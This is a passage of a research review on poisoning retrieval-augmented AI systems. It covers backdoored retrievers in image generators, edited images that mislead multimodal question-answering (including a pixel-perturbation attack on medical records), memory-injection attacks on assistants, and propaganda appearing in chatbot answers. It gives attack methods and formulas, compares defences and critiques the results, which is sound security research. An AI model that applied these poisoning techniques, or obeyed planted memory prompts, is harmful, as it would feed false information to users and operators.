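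### What the trigger did to the pictures

Fang and colleagues tested ten target classes and ten target sentences, most of them harmless. They used a second image classifier to check whether a picture showed the target class, and a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to check whether it matched the target sentence. For comparison, they adapted three earlier attacks on models like CLIP. FID, like CLIP-FID, measures image quality, and lower is better.

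| | Class-conditional | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Success without an attack | 0.25% | 0.54% |
| Success of the best earlier attack | 62.1% | 68.9% |
| Success of BadRDM | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| FID for ordinary requests, before and after | 20.7, 19.1 | 22.1, 21.6 |
| CLIP similarity for ordinary requests, before and after | 0.332, 0.336 | 0.297, 0.304 |

Each experiment ran only once, so the small differences in quality mean little. But poisoning the retriever clearly did not worsen results for ordinary requests, and the utility loss term may have improved them slightly by further training CLIP to match captions to images. An operator who compared the poisoned retriever with standard CLIP might therefore prefer the poisoned one.

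In the text-to-image test, the trigger raised the planted share of the retrieved images by 87.5 percentage points, to nearly 90%, or about 3.5 of the four images retrieved. The remaining images also tended to resemble the target, because the retriever had moved the request into that part of the embedding space. This probably explains why BadRDM kept working as k rose to 32, when planted images could make up at most an eighth of those retrieved. The attack worked about equally well with three other retrievers (ALIGN, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP), with class-conditional success between 91.0% and 91.9%.

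### A clean database does not stop it

Fang and colleagues also tested the poisoned retriever with a database that contained none of their planted images. The text-to-image attack still succeeded 81.2% of the time, because the trigger led the retriever to ordinary pictures of the target. As with *Backdoor in the Loop*, checking every stored entry would therefore not make the system safe. However, the tested sentences described everyday things, such as a house on a lake or birds in the sky. A subject that the operator had kept out of the database would presumably be harder to produce this way.

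Fang and colleagues say that the opposite combination, a clean retriever with a poisoned database, should defeat BadRDM, but they report no measurement of it. Their reasoning is sound for an arbitrary trigger, which standard CLIP should not associate with the planted images. But a backdoor can work through the database alone if the attacker fits the planted item to the trigger, as *Phantom* (2024) did for text. JOB instead fits the trigger to the planted images.

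The planted images are also hard to find. An attacker may publish only their embeddings, which save storage space but leave the operator with no images to inspect. Fang and colleagues ranked every entry by its distance from its neighbours to see whether the four planted embeddings stood out as outliers. None ranked higher than about 12,000th, and some ranked below ten millionth. However, the 24 cells of the published table contain only seven different values, repeated across images and settings. Independent measurements are unlikely to produce this pattern, so the exact ranks are probably unreliable.

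### Why fine-tuning left most of the backdoor in place

Fang and colleagues tested five defences against the text-to-image attack:

| Defence | Attack success | CLIP-FID for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| CleanCLIP | 90.3% | 5.9 |
| Unlearning | 90.2% | 4.4 |
| Text perturbation | 96.3% | 7.9 |
| UFID | 40.5% | 3.7 |

Three of these defenses retrain the retriever. Plain fine-tuning continues its training on clean image-caption pairs. CleanCLIP adds a task that trains each encoder separately, to weaken false links between text and images. Unlearning tries to erase the backdoor directly. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the stable link between trigger and target in the embedding space.

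Clean fine-tuning may have done so little because it minimizes $L_{\text{benign}}$, which the attacker already minimized while planting the backdoor. The retriever therefore makes few errors on clean pairs, and fine-tuning has little to correct. If the clean captions never contain the trigger, no term in the loss penalizes the retriever's response to it, and the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes. A trigger made of ordinary words might be easier to remove, because some clean captions would pair those words with the right images. Fang and colleagues don't report defence results for such triggers.

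Text perturbation alters the words of each request to try to break the trigger. It barely affected the attack and made ordinary pictures worse. Fang and colleagues repeated each trigger string within the request, which may have helped the attack survive, since altering one copy could leave the other intact.

UFID screens for suspicious requests without changing the retriever. It makes several variants of a request, generates a picture from each, and compares them. Variants of an ordinary request should produce fairly varied pictures, because the added or changed words affect the content. If the variants all contain a working trigger, they keep producing the attacker's target, and UFID can block the request because the pictures are too similar. It doesn't need access to any model's internals.

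UFID stopped somewhat more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its effect on ordinary requests is hard to judge from the table. The quality figures for these requests are identical to those without a defence, so they can't reflect any requests that the filter wrongly blocked, and Fang and colleagues give no false alarm rate. Requests for a very specific scene might also produce similar pictures and look suspicious. The extra pictures add computation to every request, including the vast majority that contain no trigger.

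Searching the retriever's embeddings for triggered requests worked poorly. When set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary requests, one method found 16.4% of triggered ones and another found 21.3%. If 10 of 10,000 requests contained the trigger, the better method would find about two and raise about 500 false alarms.

### When the picture and the prompt disagree

A triggered request gives the diffusion model contradictory conditions. The user may have asked for a desk, while the retrieved images show bananas. The text and the images can both enter the model through cross-attention, so the text can pull the result back towards a desk even after the retriever has returned four planted images. The JOB paper calls this a knowledge conflict and argues that attacks aimed only at retrieval do not resolve it.

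JOB deals with the conflict by choosing a trigger that helps at both stages. The attacker generates pictures of the target class with Stable Diffusion v1.5, plants the four that fit it best, and then trains a small neural network to propose five-word phrases. Each phrase goes at the end of many ordinary requests to the victim's system. A published summary of *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* gives the rewards for retrieval and generation as

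$$R_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{v\in I}\cos\big(f_t(q'),f_v(v)\big),\qquad R_{\text{gen}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{v\in I}\cos\big(f_v(x),f_v(v)\big)$$

where I is the set of planted images, q′ the request with the phrase added, x the picture that the victim's system produces, and $f_t$ and $f_v$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. $R_{\text{ret}}$ is high when the request resembles the planted images, and $R_{\text{gen}}$ is high when the finished picture does. A third reward, with a weight of 0.2, favours phrases that a language model considers fluent. Training minimizes $-R\ln P(t)$, where R is the combined reward and P(t) the network's probability of proposing phrase t, so it makes phrases with high rewards more likely.

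The resulting phrases describe the target's typical colours, markings or surroundings, much as the payload of a poisoned music caption describes a sound. This reduces the conflict because the request now partly describes what the attacker wants. However, the new words might push the picture towards the target on their own, which makes the planted images' contribution harder to measure. Testing the same phrases on a clean database would separate the two effects, but the attack columns for the unpoisoned system are blank in the supplementary results table.

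In JOB's examples, more obvious triggers failed. Adding the word "banana" to a request for a desk didn't retrieve the planted banana images or produce a banana. An instruction to ignore the request and draw only a banana also failed, in line with the ImageAuditor experiments.

JOB's developers call the attack black-box because the attacker never sees the victim's parameters, but the attacker may know more than that label suggests. The attacker computes the retrieval reward with their own copy of CLIP, and the standard version of the victim's system uses a public CLIP model for retrieval. If the two models match, the attacker can calculate the retriever's scores exactly. The search also takes 1,000 rounds per target, all after the planted images are in the database, and the generation reward requires images from the victim's system. An operator could therefore disrupt the search by limiting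 or monitoring requests.

### Why BadRDM scored 96% in one study and 40% in another

JOB's developers ran both attacks on a database of 50,000 images. They planted 60 pictures for 15 target classes. These pictures made up 0.12% of the database, a far larger share than in Fang and colleagues' test. For text-to-image generation, they used 20 target sentences and two methods of removing noise, PLMS and DDIM. Before any attack, accuracy on ordinary requests was 65.9% with PLMS and 61.8% with DDIM.

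| | BadRDM, PLMS | JOB, PLMS | BadRDM, DDIM | JOB, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success | 70.1% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Generation success | 38.2% | 52.6% | 40.4% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy on ordinary requests | 53.1% | 63.2% | 54.6% | 60.4% |

According to the summary, class-conditional results were similar, with generation success of 36.5% to 39.9% for BadRDM and 54.1% to 59.8% for JOB. The summary defines generation success as a share of the cases in which retrieval worked, so the whole text-to-image attack succeeds only 27% to 28% of the time for BadRDM and 39% to 45% for JOB.

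The gap between retrieval and generation supports the idea of a conflict, but it doesn't explain why BadRDM did so much better in its own paper. One of Fang and colleagues' experiments is also evidence against a conflict. They attacked a version of the diffusion model that receives only the retrieved images, without the text. If the text had been weakening the attack, removing it should have raised the success rate. Instead the rate fell from 96.4% to 95.5%, so the user's text seems to have barely weakened the attack.

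The poisoned encoder may have affected both the search and the text condition. Fang and colleagues describe the retriever's text encoder as turning the request into an embedding, and the request's embedding also goes to the diffusion model. If these are the same embedding, the trigger moves both the search and the text condition towards the target, so the two don't conflict. An operator who used a separate, clean encoder for the text condition would then be harder to attack than the 96.4% suggests. Neither team reports this comparison.

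The version of BadRDM in the JOB study may also have been weaker than the original. It cut accuracy on ordinary requests by 7 to 13 percentage points and worsened FID, while Fang and colleagues found no loss of quality. The two studies also used different databases, target sentences and scoring. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to BadRDM's best performance, though it suggests that the attack depends on details of the set-up.

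Methods for finding triggers against language models, adapted to JOB's task, reached generation success of up to 46.9% with PLMS and 49.7% with DDIM. JOB's lead over these methods, which also optimize their triggers, is less than half its lead over BadRDM. Retrieving more than four images made JOB less effective because irrelevant images joined the planted ones. BadRDM did not have this problem in Fang and colleagues' tests because its retriever keeps finding images of the target.

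### Who would type the trigger?

Both attacks need the trigger in the request, but an attacker gains little by typing it, since someone who wants a picture of a tiger can ask for one unless a filter blocks the subject by name. To affect other people, an attacker has to get the trigger into their requests. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), which studies backdoors in the text encoders of diffusion models, points out that users often copy prompts from untrusted sources and that prompt-rewriting tools can insert rare strings. Both routes are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

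BadRDM can use phrases that people already write as triggers, so users could set off the backdoor by accident. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with everyday expressions of liking and 97.8% with the names of painters' styles. A more common phrase affects more people but also gives the operator more strange pictures to notice. JOB gives the attacker less choice because its search determines the trigger, and few users would happen to write the exact five words it finds.

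BadRDM's other requirement, that the victim adopt the attacker's retriever, is harder to meet. An operator who downloads only the database and searches it with an official copy of CLIP avoids the attack. This should be technically easy, since the poisoning leaves the image encoder unchanged and the original text encoder still works with the stored embeddings. JOB works even when the operator uses a trusted retriever, but the attacker needs write access to the database.

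JOB's developers also tested Stability AI's image service and DALL·E 3. They simulated a poisoned database for each service, and according to the summary, an extra step turned retrieved embeddings into captions. Generation success was 49.6% with Stability AI's service and 40.3% with DALL·E 3. Because the researchers added the databases themselves, these results are not evidence that either company's product searches a database that outsiders can poison.

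It is unclear how many products would be exposed. The abstract of *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* describes these models as increasingly deployed but gives no figures. The main experiments in both studies used a research model from 2022.

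## Can an altered image put false information into the prompt?

An altered image can put false information into the prompt because in some systems the retrieved image is part of the prompt. Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, and developers connect them to image databases to answer questions about how things look. The diffusion models in the previous section used retrieved images as a guide to appearance, but these models use them as evidence, so an edited photograph can give them false information even if all the text in the database is true.

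*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pictures in which an image editor has changed one detail. One of its questions asks what Rembrandt is holding in his self-portrait as Saint Paul. The correct answer is a book, but the attacker wants the model to say a sword. The attacker edits a picture of the painting and publishes it where the operator will collect it, but cannot control any text stored alongside it.

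### Two ways to find an image

Liang and colleagues attack two common designs. In the first, a captioning model $M_{\text{cap}}$ describes each image I when it enters the database, and the retriever compares the question q with that caption. In the second, the retriever compares the question with the image directly, in a shared embedding space like CLIP's:

$$S_{1}(q,I)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f_t(q),\,f_t(M_{\text{cap}}(I))\big),\qquad S_{2}(q,I)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f_t(q),\,f_v(I)\big)$$

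Here $f_t$ embeds text and $f_v$ embeds images. Both designs return one image and pass it to the generator with the question. The first design uses the caption only as an index entry and does not pass it to the generator.

### A false caption that nobody wrote

An operator who distrusts outsiders' captions can delete them and have a model write new ones, but the altered images remain. Given the edited Rembrandt, a captioning model might describe an old man in a turban holding a sword, which matches the edited file but not the original painting. Because the caption comes from the operator's own software, later steps are likely to use it without checking. In a system that passes captions to the generator, as SmallCap does, the sword would then enter the prompt as text.

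Vis-Poison mostly relies on the opposite behaviour, in which the caption omits the false detail. Captioning models tend to describe the main subject. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small vision-language model shown a picture of a rooster spread its attention over the whole bird when asked for a caption, but concentrated on the feet when asked how many toes a rooster has. A caption that mentions only the painter and the portrait is harmless and passes any check, but it still gets the image retrieved, and the question then directs the generator to the hands.

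Liang and colleagues did not count how many captions repeated the false detail. The nearest figure comes from a test in which a fact-checker with web access blocked 41 of 180 captions of edited images. Some of those may have been false alarms, and there is no figure for unedited images to compare with. The checker also passed any claim it could not clearly refute, so it may have missed some false captions.

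An attacker can also try to choose the caption. *CaptionFool* (2026) alters 7 of the 577 patches that a captioning model splits an image into, which makes the model produce the attacker's chosen caption, whatever the image shows. This worked 94% to 96% of the time. The method targets the model's attention layers, which suggests that the attacker needs a copy of the model. The reported success rate is for captioning alone, so it does not show that such a caption would reach the top-k of a database or change an answer.

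### One plausible edit per question

Liang and colleagues built the edited images automatically. A planning model takes the question, the wrong answer and a genuine photograph and writes an editing instruction, which an image editor carries out. A third step checks whether the result clearly supports the wrong answer. They used openly available models on a single graphics card, and 4,416 of 6,046 attempts passed the check the first time. The attacker does not need to contact the target system.

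An edited copy of a genuine photograph meets the retrieval condition because it keeps nearly everything that made the original relevant. In a sample of 180 pairs, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the original and the edited copy was below 0.2 for 88.3% of pairs when the system compared captions and for 98.9% when it compared images.

For the main test, Liang and colleagues placed 1,260 of the edited images among up to 30,000 ordinary photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. The ranges below cover nine captioning models or three image retrievers, and the end-to-end figures also cover six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

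| 30,000-entry database | Edited image retrieved | Attacker's answer given, end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 40.2–58.9% |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 67.0–88.0% | 47.1–65.4% |
| Shared embedding, COCO | 66.8–84.1% | 45.6–61.2% |
| Shared embedding, Flickr30k | 70.9–87.7% | 48.1–63.9% |

Neither design was clearly safer. Within the caption design, the attack worked more often when the captions were better suited to retrieval. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system retrieved 79.8% of the edited images from the large COCO database, compared with 57.2% with captions by Llama 4 Scout. An operator who upgrades the captioning model to improve search will probably also make an attacker's edited images more likely to be retrieved.

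The database made the edited image easier to retrieve than it would often be in practice. The questions ask about particular things, such as the colour of the gutters on a named pub in Chester, while COCO and Flickr30k contain everyday scenes, so few of the 30,000 photographs can have shown the pub. A real encyclopedia or news archive might well hold a genuine picture of it, which would score almost the same as the edited copy and compete with it to be the one image retrieved. Liang and colleagues don't report a test with the originals in the database. They did pass three images to the generator instead of one, and the share of answers that matched the attacker's fell from 70.6% to 63.1% in cases where the edited image ranked first. The two extra images were COCO photographs that probably showed something else, so this result is weak evidence about competition from a genuine picture.

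Some edits misled the generators more than others. When a generator received an edited image, it gave the attacker's answer 86.9% of the time if colours had been changed, 83.0% if objects had been replaced, and 78.6% if signs or labels had been altered. The rate was lower for changes to the number of objects (58.0%) and to their arrangement (53.9%), perhaps because models are generally worse at counting and spatial relations.

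### When the model already knew the answer

Liang and colleagues also asked each generator the questions without any image. On average it answered 49.3% correctly. They then looked only at those questions and measured how often the edited image changed the correct answer to the attacker's:

$$\text{override rate}=P\big(\text{attacker's answer with the edited image}\;\big|\;\text{correct answer without an image}\big)$$

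The average was 62.4%, and the six generators ranged from 59.6% to 65.1%. Large current models therefore often change a correct answer when a retrieved picture contradicts it.

The override rate probably overstates how often an altered image makes a model abandon something it actually knows. Several of the published example questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. Consistent with this, the override rate was 69.1% on questions that two other models had both answered wrongly in advance, where a correct answer is more likely to be luck, and 60.6% on questions both had answered correctly. The generators were also instructed to answer from the retrieved image, so answering from memory would have meant disobeying the operator. Instructing them to report disagreements between the image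 and what they know might lower the rate, but the study did not test this.

Accurate text alongside the image may help more. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) gave models text passages and one image for each of 110 factual questions. They combined clean or false text with a clean image or one of seven kinds of image pollution, including edited scenes, false captions on genuine pictures, and pictures of the wrong subject. A language model scored, from 0 to 1, how well trusted evidence supported each answer. With GPT-4o-mini generating the answers, the average score was 0.908 with clean text and 0.490 with false text.

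Both averages cover all eight image conditions, seven of which were polluted. The clean-text average was 0.908, so the polluted images could have done little harm when the text was clean. Even if every answer with a clean image had scored a perfect 1, the answers with polluted images would still have averaged about 0.895. But some questions asked for short biographies, which a model can write from text without looking at the picture. Vis-Poison uses questions that depend on a visible detail. An edited image is dangerous mainly when no other retrieved item covers the same detail.

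### Planting the text as well

Most earlier attacks on these systems plant a picture together with a text that contains the false claim. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) assumes that users submit a picture with their question and that the attacker knows both. The attacker adds five image-text pairs per question to a database of 481,782. If the pairs reuse the user's picture, much as PoisonedRAG copies the question word for word, the attack succeeds 98% of the time on average and requires no access to the retriever. A second version of the attack uses different pictures and makes small, hidden changes to their pixels to move their embeddings towards that of the user's picture. This version requires full access to the retriever and succeeds 90% of the time, but it avoids putting copies of the user's picture in the database.

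An attacker can guess common questions fairly easily but can rarely guess which photograph a user will take, so the 98% figure applies best to well-known pictures that many people share.

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a local attack on one known question and a global attack on all questions at once. The local attack plants a false caption with a matching image. The paper's abstract reports success of up to 56% "under restricted access", but in the 2025 version, 56.8% was the best result for an attacker with access to the retriever, and the best result without that access was 46.4%.

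The global attack plants a single irrelevant entry, built so that the system retrieves it for any question. It reduced the accuracy of the answers to 0% on only one of the question collections, WebQA. The attack shows how badly such a system can fail, but few outside contributors could carry it out because it requires access to the retriever, the reranker and the generator.

Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, reverse Vis-Poison by leaving the picture untouched and falsifying its caption or alternative text. This suits sites where staff control the photographs but anyone can edit the descriptions. For a target question q and a fixed image I, the attacker looks for a text t that solves

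$$\max_t\ \cos\big(f_t(q),f_t(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos\big(f_v(I),f_t(t)\big)\ge\tau$$

The first part gets the entry retrieved, and the threshold τ keeps the text close enough to the picture to pass a consistency check. A language model writes many candidates containing the false claim, and the attacker keeps the one closest to the question among those above the threshold. Edemacu and Shokri report success rates of up to 91% on one question collection and 66% on another. They count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer appears in the planted caption, so a correct answer that the caption happened to mention would also count, and the true rates may be lower.

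An operator who replaced contributed captions with newly generated ones would remove the false text this attack depends on, but would not stop Vis-Poison.

### Attacking without knowing the question

The targeted attacks above assume the attacker knows the question in advance. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called M3Att that does not need this knowledge. It targets a system that receives a medical image, finds the most similar stored image, and passes that stored image and its report to a language model.

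Medical images of one type resemble each other, so their embeddings form tight clusters. The attacker takes a sample of images like those in the database and divides their embeddings into 40 clusters. For each cluster c, averaging the 50 images nearest the centre gives a target $\mu_c$. The attacker then chooses a genuine image x near each target and moves its embedding closer in small steps:

$$x^{(i+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\cos(f_v(x^{(i)}),\mu_c)\big)\Big)$$

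The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the similarity. The step α is 1/255 of the brightness range, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits each pixel's total change to 16/255 of that range (about 6%). After 500 steps, the image still looks like an ordinary scan but has become a hub for its cluster, like the altered recordings in the AudioCaps experiment.

The false information is in the report that accompanies the image. Yang and colleagues found that language models tend to correct obvious medical errors, so M3Att makes changes that a doctor could see as a difference of judgement. It alters the severity of a finding, replaces a diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or changes how urgently the report recommends follow-up.

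With poisoned entries making up less than 1% of the database, M3Att lowered performance by an average of 8.78% across five models and five datasets. The average is small mainly because most questions did not retrieve a poisoned entry, and the damage was much greater on those that did. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 93.3 at classifying colorectal tissue with a clean database and 0 on the questions that retrieved a poisoned entry. On yes/no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 73.2 with a clean database and 50.0 on the questions that retrieved a poisoned entry. The clean scores cover all questions, so some of the gap could come from the affected questions being harder.

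The individual results are also noisy. The clean scores are averages over several retrievers, and on another set of chest X-rays, Gemini 2.5's score under attack with one retriever (76.1) was higher than its clean average (72.6).

The attacker does not need to know the questions but does need a sample of similar data and an image encoder to optimize against. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting the sample from the system's own answers, much as Al-Lawati and Wang extracted captions. If the attacker lacks the encoder's parameters, M3Att estimates the gradient by changing the image slightly in random directions and comparing the resulting similarities. Each direction takes two comparisons, so even ten directions per step would mean 10,000 comparisons per image over 500 steps. Few services report similarity scores to their users, so the attacker would probably have to guess which public encoder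 the operator uses and run the search on a private copy.

### Which attacks need hidden perturbations

The success rates below use different questions, models and scoring, so they do not rank the attacks. The requirements are easier to compare.

| Attack | Knows the question? | Access to the system's models | Hidden perturbation? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vis-Poison | Yes | None | No, visible edit | 40.2–65.4% success |
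| Poisoned-MRAG, copied picture | Yes, and the user's picture | None | No | 98% success |
| Poisoned-MRAG, altered picture | Yes, and the user's picture | Retriever | Yes | 90% success |
| MM-PoisonRAG, local | Yes | None | No | Up to 46.4% success |
| MM-PoisonRAG, local | Yes | Retriever | Yes | Up to 56.8% success |
| MM-PoisonRAG, global | No | Retriever, reranker and generator | Yes | 0% accuracy on WebQA |
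| M3Att | No, but has similar data | Encoder, or its similarity scores | Yes | 8.78% average loss |

An attacker who knows the question can plant an entry relevant to it, but one who doesn't has to make a single entry look relevant to many requests, which so far has required optimizing pixels against an encoder. *One Pic Is All It Takes* (Shereen et al., 2026) reports a similar result for systems that retrieve pictures of document pages. A single planted page could disrupt the answers to any question when the attacker could optimize it against the models, but the systems resisted the attack when the attacker lacked that access.

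Keeping the encoder private therefore gives some protection against attacks on all questions, although, as with PoisonedRAG, it does little against attacks on a single predictable question. Resizing or compressing the image might also weaken hidden perturbations, because they depend on exact pixel values, but it would not remove a visible change such as a sword painted in place of a book.

### Why the caption looks normal

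A filter for odd wording looks for text that no ordinary writer would produce, such as the scrambled tokens of an optimized passage or an order addressed to a language model. A machine-written caption contains neither, and the captioning model describes an edited picture in the same style as any other, so a false caption is as fluent as a true one.

Checking whether the caption matches the picture also fails, because the caption describes the edited version. A better captioning model makes the match closer. Ha and colleagues planted pairs in which the image illustrates the false caption, and all of them passed a check of this kind. Yang and colleagues found that removing poorly matched pairs barely reduced M3Att's retrieval success.

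Comparing the text with outside facts works better, as long as the text contains the false claim. Liang and colleagues tested several attacks, using the same questions, against a checker that first looked for hidden instructions and then searched the web. It blocked every text from PoisonedEye, which relies on planted instructions, and frequently blocked the false passages of PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG, but it blocked 22.78% of Vis-Poison's captions. An image-forgery detector did worse, flagging 3.89% of the edited pictures at its default setting.

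A stricter text check would still test only what the caption mentions. If the caption of the edited Rembrandt doesn't mention his hands, even a perfect fact-checker will approve it, and the generator will still receive the picture with the sword.

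## How much of this has been seen outside the laboratory?

Liang and colleagues built the databases they attacked, as did almost everyone else whose measurements appear above. Less evidence comes from systems that the public uses. Testers have deliberately put false information into commercial assistants to see what would happen. Companies now attempt the same for profit, and Russian propaganda regularly turns up in assistants' answers, although it is often unclear whether anyone wrote it with AI in mind. No study described below traces a false answer to a person who lost money or came to harm. All of these cases involve assistants that answer in text.

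### Tests on products in use

An early example is *ConfusedPilot* (2024), which uses Copilot for Microsoft 365, a commercial assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's documents. The attacker is an untrusted employee who wants Copilot to mislead a colleague. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to misuse its authority. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything if the company lets staff add documents that Copilot searches. Copilot can link to the documents behind an answer, so a suspicious colleague could trace a false answer to its source.

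Copilot has changed since then. Microsoft (2026) reports that its protections include filters for known injection patterns and a separation between users' instructions and outside content, and that several behaviours described earlier no longer occur. It does not mention ConfusedPilot, so it is unclear whether the 2024 attack still works. Both measures target hidden instructions, so they are not designed to catch a document that simply gives a wrong sales figure.

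Assistants that search the web take in material from far more people. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* recounts how Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a false claim that he was the champion hot-dog eater among journalists. Presumably no other page covered the subject, so none competed with his for the top-k results and nothing in the prompt contradicted him. The stunt is evidence that live products will repeat an invented claim, but it tested only a subject that nobody else seems to have written about.

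This kind of influence has become a trade called generative engine optimization (GEO), the equivalent of search engine optimization for AI answers. Underhill (2026) reports in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* that the company Lasso Security used GEO techniques to promote false information by manipulating public web content.

### False facts in an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep a memory of facts and preferences across conversations, which is in effect a retrieval database that the assistant writes itself. The assistant saves short statements during one task and adds them to the prompt when a later request seems related. A false statement therefore crosses the trust boundary when the assistant saves it, perhaps weeks before it affects anything. One person's memory also holds few entries, so when the user asks about a cancelled flight, a planted entry about travel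 will have few others to compete with for retrieval.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, describes a case in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant stores this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

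This is a scenario with a simulation. The simulated agent contains no language model. It saves any text that matches three patterns, all phrases from the attacker's page, and later repeats the saved text inside a fixed sentence. The simulation makes the mechanism easy to follow but cannot show how often a real assistant would save the text. Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario".

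Other accounts make the attack sound more advanced. Forcepoint introduces its research by claiming that every finding comes from a working proof of concept. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that the attack has already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Faizan's post contains no test of any of them.

The simulated defence would reject an unconfirmed memory over a single common word such as "booking". It gives a memory 25 points for each of four warning signs and another 25 if the user has not confirmed it, and it refuses to use anything that scores 50 or more.

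Academic researchers have tested the idea on actual agents. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send requests. These requests lead the agent to record a chain of reasoning that serves the attacker. The attacker shortens the guiding text with each request, so the saved records come to look ordinary. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves those records and imitates them.

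The paper reports high success rates across several agents, but the attack requires one user's records to be available when the agent serves another. If an assistant keeps each user's memories separate, which is one of the protections the paper recommends, attackers can poison only their own. A poisoned web page can get around this isolation because the victim's own assistant reads the page and writes the memory. *Sleeper Memory Poisoning* (2026) concludes that an attacker can use such a memory to influence many later conversations.

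Microsoft found companies attempting something similar. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to write to an assistant's memory. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. They hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for adding such buttons to websites helps explain the spread.

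Unlike a poisoned page, these links deliver the instruction as if the user had typed it, so a system that separates users' instructions from outside content would treat it as the user's own. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a whole site may trust the comments that strangers leave there.

The wording of the prompts makes the companies' intention clear, but how well the prompts worked is unclear. Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared as a trusted source in an assistant's saved memories. For the real prompts, it reports only that success varied between assistants and over time. It does not say how many people clicked, how many memories changed, or whether later recommendations differed.

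### What Demos found in July 2026

Research on Russian propaganda has the opposite gap, because it measures answers but it is hard to establish from it what caused them. The most widely reported study is *GEO for Geopolitics* by Miller, Perry and Devine, published by the British think tank Demos. It uses "RAG poisoning" to mean deliberately manipulating online information so that AI models will spread a false account.

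*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study of material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The team took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products, and wrote prompts about them in English, French and German. The team put these prompts to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

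Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, gives the total as 3,000 responses. Spread evenly, this would be four for each combination of claim, model and language. The results were:

| What the response did | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% | 498 |
| Discussed the topic without identifying the source as sanctioned | 30.9% | 927 |
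| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% | 1,560 |

The first two rows add up to almost half, but this total would be a poor measure of how often the models spread the propaganda. Responses in the second row left out something the reader should know about the source, but they didn't necessarily present the claim as true.

The 16.6% also applies only to prompts that the team built from the foundation's own claims, so the foundation's articles were likely to be among the closest matches. PoisonedRAG gets the same advantage by copying the question into the poisoned entry. A person who asks whether Ukraine puts soldiers' bodies into meat has probably seen the claim already, and more general questions about the war might retrieve different pages.

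The study's percentages also don't measure how often consumer products such as ChatGPT would have given such answers. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the study used GPT-4.1 Mini, a model it had since retired and had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the bare model in the study from its finished assistant, which has extra checks. Both companies have an interest in saying this, but a developer's interface and a consumer product can search and filter differently.

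### Why a citation does not prove poisoning

Other tests of the same kind have produced very different figures. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on how chatbots handled claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question on a small scale. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources across five languages. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics that mainstream media hardly cover.

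| Test | Systems | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Popular chatbots | Repeated a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Popular chatbots | Repeated a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| Miller and colleagues | Five models | Endorsed or legitimized the claim | 16.6% |
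| GDI | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Repeated a contested or false claim, with or without a warning | 70%, 71% |

The first two figures are as reported in *Haversack of RAG*, flyingpenguin's hostile but useful blog post about the Demos study. The post also reports that Alyukov and colleagues found links to the Pravda network in 8% of answers, mostly with warnings, and almost only when a prompt matched a story that appeared nowhere else.

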